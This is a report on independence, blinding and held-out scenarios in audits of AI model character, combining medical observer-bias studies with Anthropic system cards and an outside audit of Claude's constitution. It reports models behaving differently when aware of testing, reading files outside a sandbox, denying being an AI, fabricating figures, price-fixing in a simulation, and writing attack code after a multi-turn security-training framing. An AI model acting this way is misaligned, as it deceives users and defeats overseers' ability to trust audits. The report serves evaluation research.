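# Independence and blinding of teams that audit AI model character

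## What a character audit measures and how its score can be inflated

A character audit tests whether an AI model behaves as its developer intended, such as whether it is honest, warm without flattering people, or willing to stop when a user tells it to. The companies behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT test new models before release and publish the results in a report called a system card. Often the company that runs the audit also wrote the standard and trained the model to meet it. Drug trials and company accounting have long-standing rules for dividing such jobs among different people, and sometimes for keeping judges from knowing whose work they are judging. Whether such rules would help character audits depends on how an audit arrives at its score and where that process can go wrong.

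A character audit compares a model's behaviour with its character specification, a document that sets out the values, traits and conduct its developer wants it to have. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be very helpful and also honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Much of the document is guidance for judgement. *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model has to apply broad principles in unfamiliar situations, and Anthropic keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. The company grants that rules make conduct easier to test. Anyone can check whether a model helped to build a banned weapon, but two honest graders can disagree about whether it was caring.

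Character training is meant to give a model the traits in its specification. *Open Character Training* (2025) is a public example. A stronger model is given a short constitution and writes sample answers, which the model in training learns to prefer to its own. The model in training then trains on texts in which it reflects on the constitution or talks with a copy of itself. The researchers rated each trait before and after training with an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. A constitution for a "loving" assistant lowered arrogance, even though the constitutions focused on what the model should do. Different starting models also ended up with similar preferences. These results show that this kind of training does change a model's character. The same team also wrote the constitutions and designed the measurement, which is normal in research but makes an audit's results hard to interpret.

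### One audit, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a much larger test, the company's automated behavioral audit. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The audit covers much besides character, including help with weapons and reckless use of software tools. But one of its measures is whether the model acts against the letter or spirit of the constitution, and ten others concern traits such as warmth, humour and condescension.

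The work starts from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 audit scenarios. Each describes a situation in which to place the target model, the model under test. In one invented example, a baker who needs a loan has overstated last year's sales and asks the model to polish the application.

A second model, the investigator, runs each scenario. It can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model), play the baker, supply a fake spreadsheet, and write replies as the target to see whether the target continues from them. If the target objects to the false figure, the investigator can rewind and try a friendlier or more desperate baker. A single session can hold dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target gets real tools on an isolated computer, at times with copies of Anthropic's own code. For Mythos 5.1, the investigators were the earlier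 model Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards. Each investigator ran every conversation scenario once, so about 2,100 scenarios produced about 4,100 sessions.

A judge model, also Mythos 5, then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, whatever the subject. The baker's transcript, for example, is scored on honesty and warmth but also on political propaganda and harmful sexual content. The judge skips a dimension only when it could not apply. Anthropic averages the scores for each dimension over all the sessions and reports the average with a 95% confidence interval, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

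Because the score is an average over all sessions, a model could fail every test of a trait and barely change its score if few sessions test that trait. Suppose only 40 of the 4,100 sessions give the target a real chance to be condescending, and it scores nine points worse than it should in all 40. The average moves by 9 × 40 / 4,100, or about 0.09 of a point. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios and are often hard to interpret, and it recommends the scores mainly for comparing models. In those comparisons, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5, though it was less warm and less funny than Mythos 5.

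Other designs give numbers that are easier to interpret, such as the violation rate, which is the share of transcripts in which the target breaks its specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an audit by outside researchers, splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets and reports violation rates. Anthropic has also run a narrower test, described in the summary *Constitutional Adherence*. That test briefs the investigator on 40 areas where the constitution asks for something that a generically well-behaved model would not do by default, and it uses a scale from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment.

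### Who does what

An audit involves seven jobs, counting the work before and after it. Someone writes the specification, and someone turns it into training data. A scenario writer thinks up the situations. Anthropic says its own researchers do this by hypothesising a failure, writing it up as a simulated deployment, and running it against models with Petri, the company's open-source auditing tool. An investigator plays the scenario out, and a grader, either a person or a judge model, scores the transcript. An analyst turns thousands of scores into findings, and someone decides whether to release the model. One person can hold several of these jobs. The table shows what the person or model in each job could know and gain when nobody separates the jobs.

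| Role | Could know | Could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Specification author | The intent behind each passage | Evidence that the document works |
| Training-data author | What the training covers; past audit failures | Credit for a better score |
| Scenario writer | Weak spots of earlier models; perhaps the training data | Credit for finding failures, or thanks for a smooth launch |
| Investigator (usually a model) | The purpose of the scenario; the target's name | Nothing material, though it may share the target's habits |
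| Grader | Which model wrote the transcript; the result colleagues hope for | A person: goodwill. A model: nothing material, though it may favour its own family |
| Analyst | Every score, good and bad | A clean story to publish |
| Release decision-maker | The analyst's summary; the launch date | Revenue, and a lead over rivals |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, shows how an analyst's summary reaches a decision-maker. Before staff could use the model in coding tools, a team from several departments had 24 hours to run about a dozen lightweight checks. The findings went into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block on internal use. The decision did not concern release. The checks missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only in later internal use. Anthropic partly blamed the short window, which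 drew attention to the most blatant failures.

### Three routes to inflation

Inflation is how much better a model scores in an audit than it behaves in situations it wasn't trained for. If a model breaks its specification in 2% of audit transcripts but in 6% of comparable situations outside its training, the inflation is four percentage points. The newest model's score is probably inflated the most, because that model has had the most exposure to the tests and its launch is at stake. Uneven inflation distorts comparisons between models, whereas equal inflation would do them little harm.

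**Leakage** is any path by which the content of audit scenarios reaches the training data, or the reverse. The crude form is copying, as when a training-data author sees that the last model failed the baker scenario and writes 300 dialogues about small businesses with doctored accounts. The next model passes that scenario but may still help a landlord misstate the size of a flat, and the audit would not detect this.

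Leakage can also be accidental. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Developers collect training data from the same public web. Anthropic limits what it shares of its audit scenarios because later models could learn from them to recognise the test.

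People's decisions during training can also inflate the score, in a less obvious way. Suppose a team looks at the audit score of each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and keeps the changes that raise the score. The audit then influences training even though no scenario text entered the data. Anthropic's stated aim of minimising overlap between tests and training would not by itself prevent this.

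Developers worry about fixes that are too narrow. In a post on its safety training, Anthropic recalled that after Claude 4 it was unclear which remedies would work beyond the specific scenarios it had caught. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, while newly written scenarios continue to reveal concerning behaviour in simulated deployments. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would new scenarios that probe different weaknesses, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

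**Graders who see what they expect** can inflate a score even without leakage. Suppose the target tells the baker that the application is strong and that the sales figure needs correcting before it goes out. A grader who knows that this is the new model, and that its training was supposed to cure flattery, may interpret the praise as tact. The same grader might have called the same response flattery with a correction tacked on if it had come from last year's model. Both interpretations are honest, but if this bias raises the score by half a point in every session, the average also rises by half a point, more than five times the effect of the 40 outright failures above.

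Model graders can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts slightly more leniently when its instructions named Claude as the writer. The investigator also affects the results, because it controls how hard to push and when to give up. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that changing the investigator changed the precise findings, although the overall trends between models held.

**Selective choice or reporting of tests** can inflate a score without any false statement. The choice of scenarios alone can bias a comparison. For example, some sessions in the Mythos Preview audit continued real episodes in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic noted that a new model that behaved just as badly, but in other situations, would look better. It expected the effect to be small and mainly to favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had supplied none of the episodes.

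Having dozens of dimensions makes selective reporting easy. Suppose a new model matches the old one on all 40 dimensions, and the dimensions vary independently (real ones overlap, so this is rough). At the usual 95% standard, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" improvement by luck is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. A developer could highlight that one in the summary without saying anything false. It helps to also report the dimensions that got worse, as Anthropic did for warmth.

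Before publishing the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, along with access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model judged the draft accurate and candid, and wrote that its reservations "concern selection rather than accuracy". The draft described one incident in which the model under test had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, but covered two related observations only in aggregate. It also left out a borderline audit result and some blind spots that staff knew about. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the two observations, that the audit result was within noise, and that no feasible number of sessions could characterise very rare behaviours. These are decent reasons,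 but a reader outside the company cannot check them, and the reviewer was the company's own model.

### Independence, blinding and held-out scenarios

Independence means that the evaluators do not answer to, depend on or share work with the people whose work they test. Blinding means withholding information that could sway a person or model in the audit, such as which model wrote a transcript. Held-out scenarios are audit scenarios kept out of the training data and hidden from the people who train the model. An audit can have any one of these without the other two.

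An audit can have independence, blinding or held-out scenarios without the other two. A university group that downloads Petri, runs its public scenarios on Claude and grades transcripts labelled with the model's name has only independence, because any developer could have trained on those scenarios and the graders know which model they are grading. A training team that mixes its new model's transcripts with the old model's and removes the names before scoring them has blinding, but it is grading its own work and may have been tuning against those scenarios for months. A developer's own evaluation staff have only held-out scenarios if they keep a fresh set that the trainers cannot open, but grade by name for a manager who wants to ship the model.

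Held-out scenarios can prevent leakage, as long as nobody gives the trainers results detailed enough to reconstruct the scenarios. They don't stop graders from scoring a model too generously because they hope it does well. Blinding the graders to the model's identity does, at least when the model's style doesn't reveal it. Blinding can also reduce selective reporting if analysts fix their exclusions and headline measures before they learn which scores belong to which model.

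Independence is the main remedy for selection, but it works only if the independent party controls which tests are run and which results are published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers see only the reviews that nobody vetoed. Independence is a weaker remedy for leakage and expectation, because an outsider can unknowingly use leaked scenarios and can also expect certain results, including that a company's model is worse than the company claims.

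A target may also score well because it recognises that it is in a test, and none of these measures addresses that. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 took it in 53%, down from 57%. peralice spent a couple of days on this, tested only one very obvious trap, and calls the work tentative.

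Anthropic still uses the automated behavioral audit for the newer Mythos 5.2, and it looks in the model's internal workings for awareness of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company's own scoring linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so outsiders cannot correct the scores for it.

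## How much blinding and independence change results in other fields

Medicine has the best measurements of how blinding changes a grader's scores. In a few clinical trials, two people assessed the same patients, but only one knew which treatment each patient had received. The evidence on independence comes mostly from education, crime prevention and the courts, where researchers have found it harder to separate bias from other explanations.

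### Two assessors, the same patients

For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and obtained usable results from 21, covering 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no, and most required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

The researchers measured each treatment's effect with an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed treatment divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 means that the treatment helped. For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio from the blinded verdicts and another from the non-blinded ones, then divided the second by the first. The average result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval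 0.43 to 0.96), which means that assessors who knew which patients had received the new treatment made it look better, on average, than it was.

The individual trials varied widely around that average, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4. The non-blinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21 trials, but in one trial of a drug for an eye infection they were much less optimistic than the blinded assessors.

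To apply the 0.64 figure to a character audit, suppose an old model breaks its specification in 15% of transcripts and new training really halves the odds of a violation.

- The old model's odds are 15/85, or 0.176. Half of that is 0.088, which corresponds to a true violation rate of 8.1%.
- Graders with the average bias would report an odds ratio of 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32. The new model's odds would then appear to be 0.056, a violation rate of 5.3%.

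The inflation in this example is 2.8 percentage points. The two ends of the confidence interval give reported rates of 3.7% and 7.8%, so graders might miss more than half of the remaining violations or hardly any. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor, because nobody can predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a single trial. For the same reason, this example doesn't justify subtracting 2.8 points from a published audit score.

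The example also assumes that the graders score the old model correctly. In the trials, however, non-blinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control group and 35% fewer in the treated group. Graders who erred this way on the old and new models would report violation rates of 12.3% and 5.3% instead of the true 15% and 8.1%. The reported drop of 7.0 percentage points would be very close to the true drop of 6.9. But a developer could announce a 57% cut in violations when the true cut was 46%, and both models would look safer than they are.

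A few wrong verdicts are enough to cause this bias. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed it, and in one multiple sclerosis trial, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. In the audit example, misgrading 28 of every 1,000 transcripts from the new model would cause it. Blinded and non-blinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials that had the data, so most of their disagreements must have cancelled out, and the few that didn't were enough to change the result.

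A companion study is more relevant to the many character audits that score transcripts on a scale. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients, in which assessors rated outcomes such as the severity of wrinkles or Parkinson's disease. Non-blinded assessors reported a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so knowing the treatment exaggerated the effect by about 68%, with a wide interval of 14% to 230%.

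The most biased trial in the set compared two wrinkle fillers. Blinded investigators rated the new filler better by 0.47 standard deviations, while the investigators who had given the injections rated it better by 1.57. The rating scale had a very good record of agreement between raters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect). Hróbjartsson and colleagues conclude that good agreement does not prevent bias, since raters who share a hope can agree and all be wrong. So a developer that validates its graders by checking how often they agree has not shown that they are unbiased.

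The blinded investigators in the wrinkle trial, however, worked from photographs, while the unblinded ones saw the patients' faces in person. In the ten trials where blinded and unblinded assessors used different procedures, the average bias was 0.30 of a standard deviation. In the six where they used the same procedure, it was 0.09, with an interval from 0.24 in the treatment's favour to 0.06 against it. These subgroups are small and their intervals overlap, and the researchers did not think differences in procedure explained their result. But two graders in a character audit would read the same transcript, so the smaller figure may be the better guide.

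### Why a much larger study found no effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, compared blinded and non-blinded trials within 142 published meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of similar treatments. Its analysis of assessors of subjective outcomes covered 397 trials, about half of which had blinded assessors. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.86 to 1.18. On average, trials reported about the same benefits whether or not their assessors were blinded. The study also found no clear sign of more bias for more subjective outcomes.

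Hróbjartsson also co-wrote this study, and the team said the result surprised them. Both findings can still be correct.

The earlier studies measured what happens when two people judge the same patients. MetaBLIND measured whether trials without blinding, taken as a group, report larger effects, and those trials differ from blinded ones in other ways. Blinded trials were more likely to have hidden from recruiters which treatment the next patient would get, and more likely to have complete data. Moustgaard and colleagues would expect such differences to make blinding look more important than it is. They say the opposite could also happen. Trials that mimic everyday practice, with all kinds of patients and loose control over whether they take their pills, may skip blinding and also find smaller benefits, which could offset the generous ratings of unblinded assessors. Adjusting for trial size,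 missing data and a few other features one at a time made no material difference, but the team could not adjust for everything.

Trials can also be misclassified, because a trial counts as blinded even if its assessors guessed who got which treatment, and some published reports describe their blinding badly. Both problems push the ratio between blinded and unblinded trials' results towards 1, which would mean no difference. Studies of paired assessors are limited because few trials have two sets of assessors. Of the 21 trials in the 2012 study, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, so the results may not hold for medicine in general.

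The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96 in the 2012 study and from 0.86 to 1.18 in MetaBLIND. Both include a true average of about 0.9, which would be a modest bias in favour of the new treatment.

Later reviews report different figures. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies of paired assessors and got 0.86. It got 0.82 when it pooled comparisons between different trials, but rated nearly all the underlying studies as probably or definitely at high risk of bias. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 41 studies and got 0.69 for subjective outcomes, a finding it rated as high certainty.

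Bias from non-blinded assessors can also be very small. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined cancer trials in which everyone at the hospital knew who was getting which drug, and a central panel assessed the outcomes again. Local doctors slightly overestimated how well the drugs delayed tumour growth, but did not overestimate how often tumours responded. Both assessments covered the same patients, so differences between trials can't explain the small bias. One likely reason is that most cancer trials judge tumours by measuring scans against published criteria, so the assessor's hopes have less influence on the result. Selective reporting may also explain it, since only about 62% of the trials that used both kinds of assessor for tumour growth reported both results.

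Side effects are the medical outcome most like a specification violation, because in both cases assessors are looking for something the product's maker would rather they didn't find. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared trials and also found that blinding assessors made no difference on average.

In the table, a ratio below 1 means that assessors who knew the treatment judged it more favourably. In the tumour response row, a ratio above 1 would mean this instead.

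| Source | Comparison | Sample | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Same patients, yes-or-no outcomes | 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013 | Same patients, rating scales | 16 trials | 0.23 standard deviations more benefit (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Same patients, three studies pooled | 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
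| Funada and colleagues | Same patients, tumour growth | 92 reports | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) |
| Funada and colleagues | Same patients, tumour response | 74 reports | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, subjective outcomes | 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Different trials, side effects | 858 trials | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |
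| Wang and colleagues | Survey of earlier studies, subjective outcomes | 41 studies in the whole survey | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

Someone designing a character audit has to decide whether to tell graders which model they are reading, and should give the paired comparisons more weight because only they isolate the effect of that kind of knowledge. They suggest that there is bias on average for subjective outcomes, but that it is probably smaller than 0.64 when both assessors see the same material and close to zero when strict criteria determine the verdict.

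### People who evaluate their own product

Blinding does not address who runs the evaluation. Some of the clearest evidence on how this affects results comes from education, because the US government's What Works Clearinghouse collects evaluations of school programmes. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used its data to compare evaluations that a programme's developer had carried out or paid for with independent ones. The paper reviewed more than 150 studies, according to the magazine Kappan. Average effects were substantially larger in the developers' evaluations.

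The researchers concluded that the whole gap could not be explained by developers who pay for research having better programmes. The abstract, reprinted in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), mentions evidence against that explanation. Wolf has suggested other causes. Developers may leave unfavourable results unpublished, exclude students who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests to measure success. In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf allowed that there was some fraud but attributed more of the effect to pride, because developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best.

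All of these could happen in a character audit, and blinding the graders would not prevent any of them. Graders who don't know which model wrote a transcript can score every one fairly while the developer drops awkward scenarios or withholds a bad result.

Criminologists have argued about the same pattern. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) replied to a paper in which Manuel Eisner reviewed growing evidence that crime prevention programmes look better when their developers evaluate them. Eisner set out two explanations. On the "high fidelity" view, developers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the programme properly. On the "cynical" view, developers have a conflict of interest that biases their analysis.

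Sherman and Strang object that the cynical view can also apply to independent evaluators, who may want the attention that comes with showing that a popular programme fails. They cite an experiment on police patrols in Kansas City, whose independent evaluators reported that extra patrols had no effect on crime. The experiment covered only 15 patrol beats, too few to detect effects on particular crimes, and Sherman and Strang say it misled the field for almost two decades. A later trial covering 110 crime hot spots reached the opposite conclusion.

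Sherman and Strang also offer a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. Across 12 randomised trials, the eight that independent evaluators analysed showed more benefit than the four that Sherman and Strang analysed themselves. This is a reason not to assume that independence always lowers a score. The evidence is weak, though, because the trials took place in different countries and Sherman and Strang were defending developers like themselves.

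The history of those trials also shows how hard it is to tell who is independent. Seven of the eight took place in Britain, where Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University was the independent evaluator. The government asked Sherman and Strang, as developers, to comment on a draft of the final report. Sherman argued that Shapland should count how often people reoffended as well as whether they reoffended at all. Shapland added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials combined, though no single trial reached statistical significance. The suggestion may well have been right, but a key favourable result in the independent evaluation began with a comment from the developers. Sherman and Strang note that almost none of this history had appeared in any written report, so a reader could not have worked out how independent each evaluation was. Readers of an AI audit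 would have the same problem if they were told only that an outside group carried it out.

In psychotherapy research, "researcher allegiance" means a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than its rivals, often because the researcher helped develop it. Allegiance can affect a trial before anyone scores an outcome, for example through a weak comparison treatment or better training for the favoured therapists. Blinding the assessors addresses only part of the problem. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, of which 44 reported blinded assessors. These 44 included all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings, although five of the 18 did not explain how they kept the assessors blind. But 26 of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in, and people in talking therapy usually know which treatment they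 are getting.

Lack of blinding may distort results most when patients report their own outcomes. For these outcomes, Wang and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) for trials without blinded patients, a much stronger effect than for assessors, though they were only moderately certain of it. Moustgaard and colleagues again found little sign of an effect, with a ratio of 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34). An audit that asks a model to describe its own honesty resembles a trial that relies on patients' questionnaires.

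### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

Outsiders can still have a stake in the result, because someone usually hires them to do the work. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses, but it is hard to study there because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. A psychiatrist who testifies for the prosecution and rates the defendant as dangerous may have held that view regardless of who hired them.

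In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and misled some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The aim was to remove the effect of lawyers choosing their experts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The participants scored each offender on two widely used instruments for assessing the risk of reoffending.

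Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap that large would put the average prosecution expert's score above those of about 80% of the defence experts. The typical difference was smaller, but these were trained experts using established instruments, and the groups differed only in who they believed had hired them.

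Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers later sent the experts their scores to compare with the others', and the experts still did not recognise their own bias. An auditor's sincere assurance that a fee made no difference is therefore weak evidence.

In AI audits, this finding applies to every kind of outsider. A firm hired by the developer may be too lenient, and a group funded by one of the developer's critics may be too harsh. Courts seldom use blinding, but it is a partial remedy, because a grader who doesn't know who commissioned the audit can't tell which side to favour. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, instead changed who chose and paid the auditor.

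### What carries over to character audits

The findings on subjective scoring apply most directly to character audits. Judging whether a model was caring or condescending is more like rating a patient's general improvement than recording a death, and graders' hopes can affect the score in the same way. Other parts of a specification are closer to the cancer trials. Graders can check the transcript to see whether the model told the baker in the earlier example that the sales figure was false, and blinding would probably change little for a question like that, so auditors with limited time should blind the scoring of vague traits first.

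The findings about assessors with a stake in the outcome also apply to audits of model character, at least when the auditors are people. Staff who spent months on a model's training have as much reason to hope for a good result as the doctors who injected the wrinkle filler. Judge models have no career or fee to protect, and none of these studies involved one, so the figures for human assessors can't be used to estimate the size of a judge model's bias. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 marked slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written a transcript, but this shows only that a model's scores can also shift with the information it is given.

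Eisner's "high fidelity" explanation applies less to AI audits. A school programme can fail when its inventor doesn't run it, but an AI model is the same file whoever tests it. An outsider can still set the model up badly, with the wrong system prompt or missing tools, and a developer could fairly object.

Unlike doctors, auditors can rerun a model as often as they like, which reduces random error but not bias. For the graders who report a violation rate of 5.3% when the true rate is 8.1%, a sample of 200 transcripts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.2% to 8.4%, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 transcripts, the interval narrows to between 4.9% and 5.7%, which excludes the true rate and makes readers more confident in a wrong answer.

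Extra runs are more useful for measuring the bias itself. An auditor can have the same transcripts scored twice, once with the model's name attached and once without, as the paired medical trials did with patients. This gives the audit its own estimate of the bias, so it doesn't have to rely on a figure from medicine. The second round should use different graders, or a judge model with no memory of the first. The comparison also requires that graders who aren't given the name can't recognise the model from its style, which auditors can check by asking them to guess.

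The clinical evidence has no good counterpart to leakage. A wound cannot adapt to the features an assessor will examine, and a drug company cannot quickly adjust a pill to suit a scoring sheet it has seen. But if a developer has trained a model on the audit's scenarios, the score will be inflated even though perfectly blinded graders will judge every response correctly.

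## Whether outside testers of AI models find more than developers do

Medicine can measure observer bias because some trials had two people judge the same patients. AI research lacks such a direct comparison, since no developer appears to have published a character audit that an outside team repeated on the same model with the same scenarios. The available evidence consists of outside audits, an exercise between two rival developers, reviews of one developer's internal documents and a handful of incidents. Outside testers have found serious failures that developers had not reported, but have also missed many that developers did report.

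### An outside audit of Claude's constitution

The most detailed comparison comes from the 2026 audit mentioned earlier. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets. For each tenet, they used Claude Opus 4.5 as the investigator in Petri to put the target model through an adversarial scenario of up to 30 turns.

A Claude model then scored each transcript on 38 dimensions. Copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the transcripts with high scores for worrying conduct. They read the constitution and the transcript and ruled each suspected violation confirmed, borderline or false. Borderline cases went to another round that allowed only a yes or no. The lead researcher also spot-checked transcripts, including some that the judge had not flagged.

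The table gives the counts from the audit's main results and from its appendix. The 95% confidence intervals for the main results were calculated for this report using Wilson's method.

| Target model | Main results | 95% interval | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 of 200 (15.0%) | 10.7% to 20.6% | 27 of 200 (13.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 205 (7.3%) | 4.5% to 11.7% | 8 of 205 (3.9%) |
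| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 204 (4.4%) | 2.3% to 8.2% | 7 of 204 (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 238 (2.9%) | 1.4% to 5.9% | 6 of 241 (2.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 205 (2.0%) | 0.8% to 4.9% | 2 of 205 (1.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 of 267 (12.4%) | 8.9% to 16.8% | 27 of 267 (10.1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 of 207 (15.0%) | 10.8% to 20.5% | 22 of 207 (10.6%) |

Google and OpenAI did not train the last two models on Anthropic's constitution, so those models serve as a rough control. The newer Claude models did much better than either of them or Sonnet 4. The outside researchers were "fairly impressed", and their verdict was favourable to Anthropic on the broad question of whether Claude had come to follow its specification more closely.

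The audit is too small for finer comparisons. The intervals for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 overlap almost entirely, so these figures don't show which model follows the constitution better. The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate, because the researchers saved money by not repeating each tenet several times.

The main results and the appendix also have different counts for Sonnet 4.5, with 15 violations in the main results and 8 in the appendix, perhaps because the counts come from different versions of the analysis. The difference matters because, according to the researchers, Anthropic's special training on the constitution began with Opus 4.5, so the gap between the two models is some evidence of whether that training worked. Opus 4.5 has 9 violations in the main results and 7 in the appendix, so the gap is 6 in the former and only 1 in the latter. Even a gap of 6 would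 arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two models were equally likely to break a tenet.

The evidence for the later fall, from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, is stronger. A split as lopsided as 15 to 4 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, though one as lopsided as the appendix's 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time.

### What each side missed

The researchers compared their findings with the system cards for five of the models. Anthropic reported in its card for Opus 4.5 that the model had refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. In the MATS audit, the same model wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems after the investigator presented the task as training for security analysts. It had refused when the investigator claimed to be a penetration tester, an academic or a novelist. Anthropic's test used single messages, whereas the investigator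 could build up a plausible story over many turns.

The outside testers also caught Claude denying that it was an AI. An operator had instructed Opus 4.6 to act as a customer service employee called Megan Rivera. A user asked five times whether they were talking to a person, and the model claimed each time to be human. It admitted to being an AI only when the user threatened to close the account. Such denials make up four of the seven violations in the model's main results. Under the constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but it should also lean towards following operators. The researchers suspect that failures like this one come partly from the constitution itself.

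Their third major finding was fabrication, which they found with a different tool, SURF. It starts with a description of a bad behaviour, tries many single prompts, and narrows its search to those that trigger the behaviour most reliably. The researchers used it on the 55 highest-priority tenets and confirmed 106 violations by Sonnet 4.6, of which 72% were fabrications. In one, the model correctly calculated a monthly deposit of $132.42, then endorsed the $154.47 the user had demanded and invented an accounting adjustment to explain the difference.

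SURF's 106 violations may not contradict the statement in Anthropic's card that hallucination was improving, although the researchers present the two as in direct conflict. SURF searches for prompts that make a model fail, so the violations don't measure how often the model makes things up in ordinary use. A model could fabricate less often than its predecessor and still fail reliably on prompts found this way.

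Anthropic had found many problems that the outside testers missed. Petri found no breaches of the constitution's absolute prohibitions by Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's card described a case in which the model recognised that a chemical synthesis would produce fentanyl and gave detailed guidance anyway. The card for Sonnet 4.6 described the model lying to suppliers and trying to fix prices in a business simulation.

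Some of Anthropic's findings depended on access the outsiders lacked. In one test, Opus 4.5 came across a fake scandal about Anthropic in its search results and wrote a positive summary. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found activity they associate with holding back one's true thoughts. An outsider using the public product would have seen only the summary.

The researchers listed the findings that only one side had reported. For the four Claude models, about 45 findings appeared only in the cards and about 22 only in the audit. For GPT-5.2, about 5 appeared only in the card and about 12 only in the audit. OpenAI's card for that model was 27 pages long, while Anthropic's cards ran from 134 to 213 pages. The totals are rough because the lists mix serious failures with minor ones and a few reassuring results, but they suggest that outside testers add the most when the developer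 has published little about a model.

### How independent the audit was

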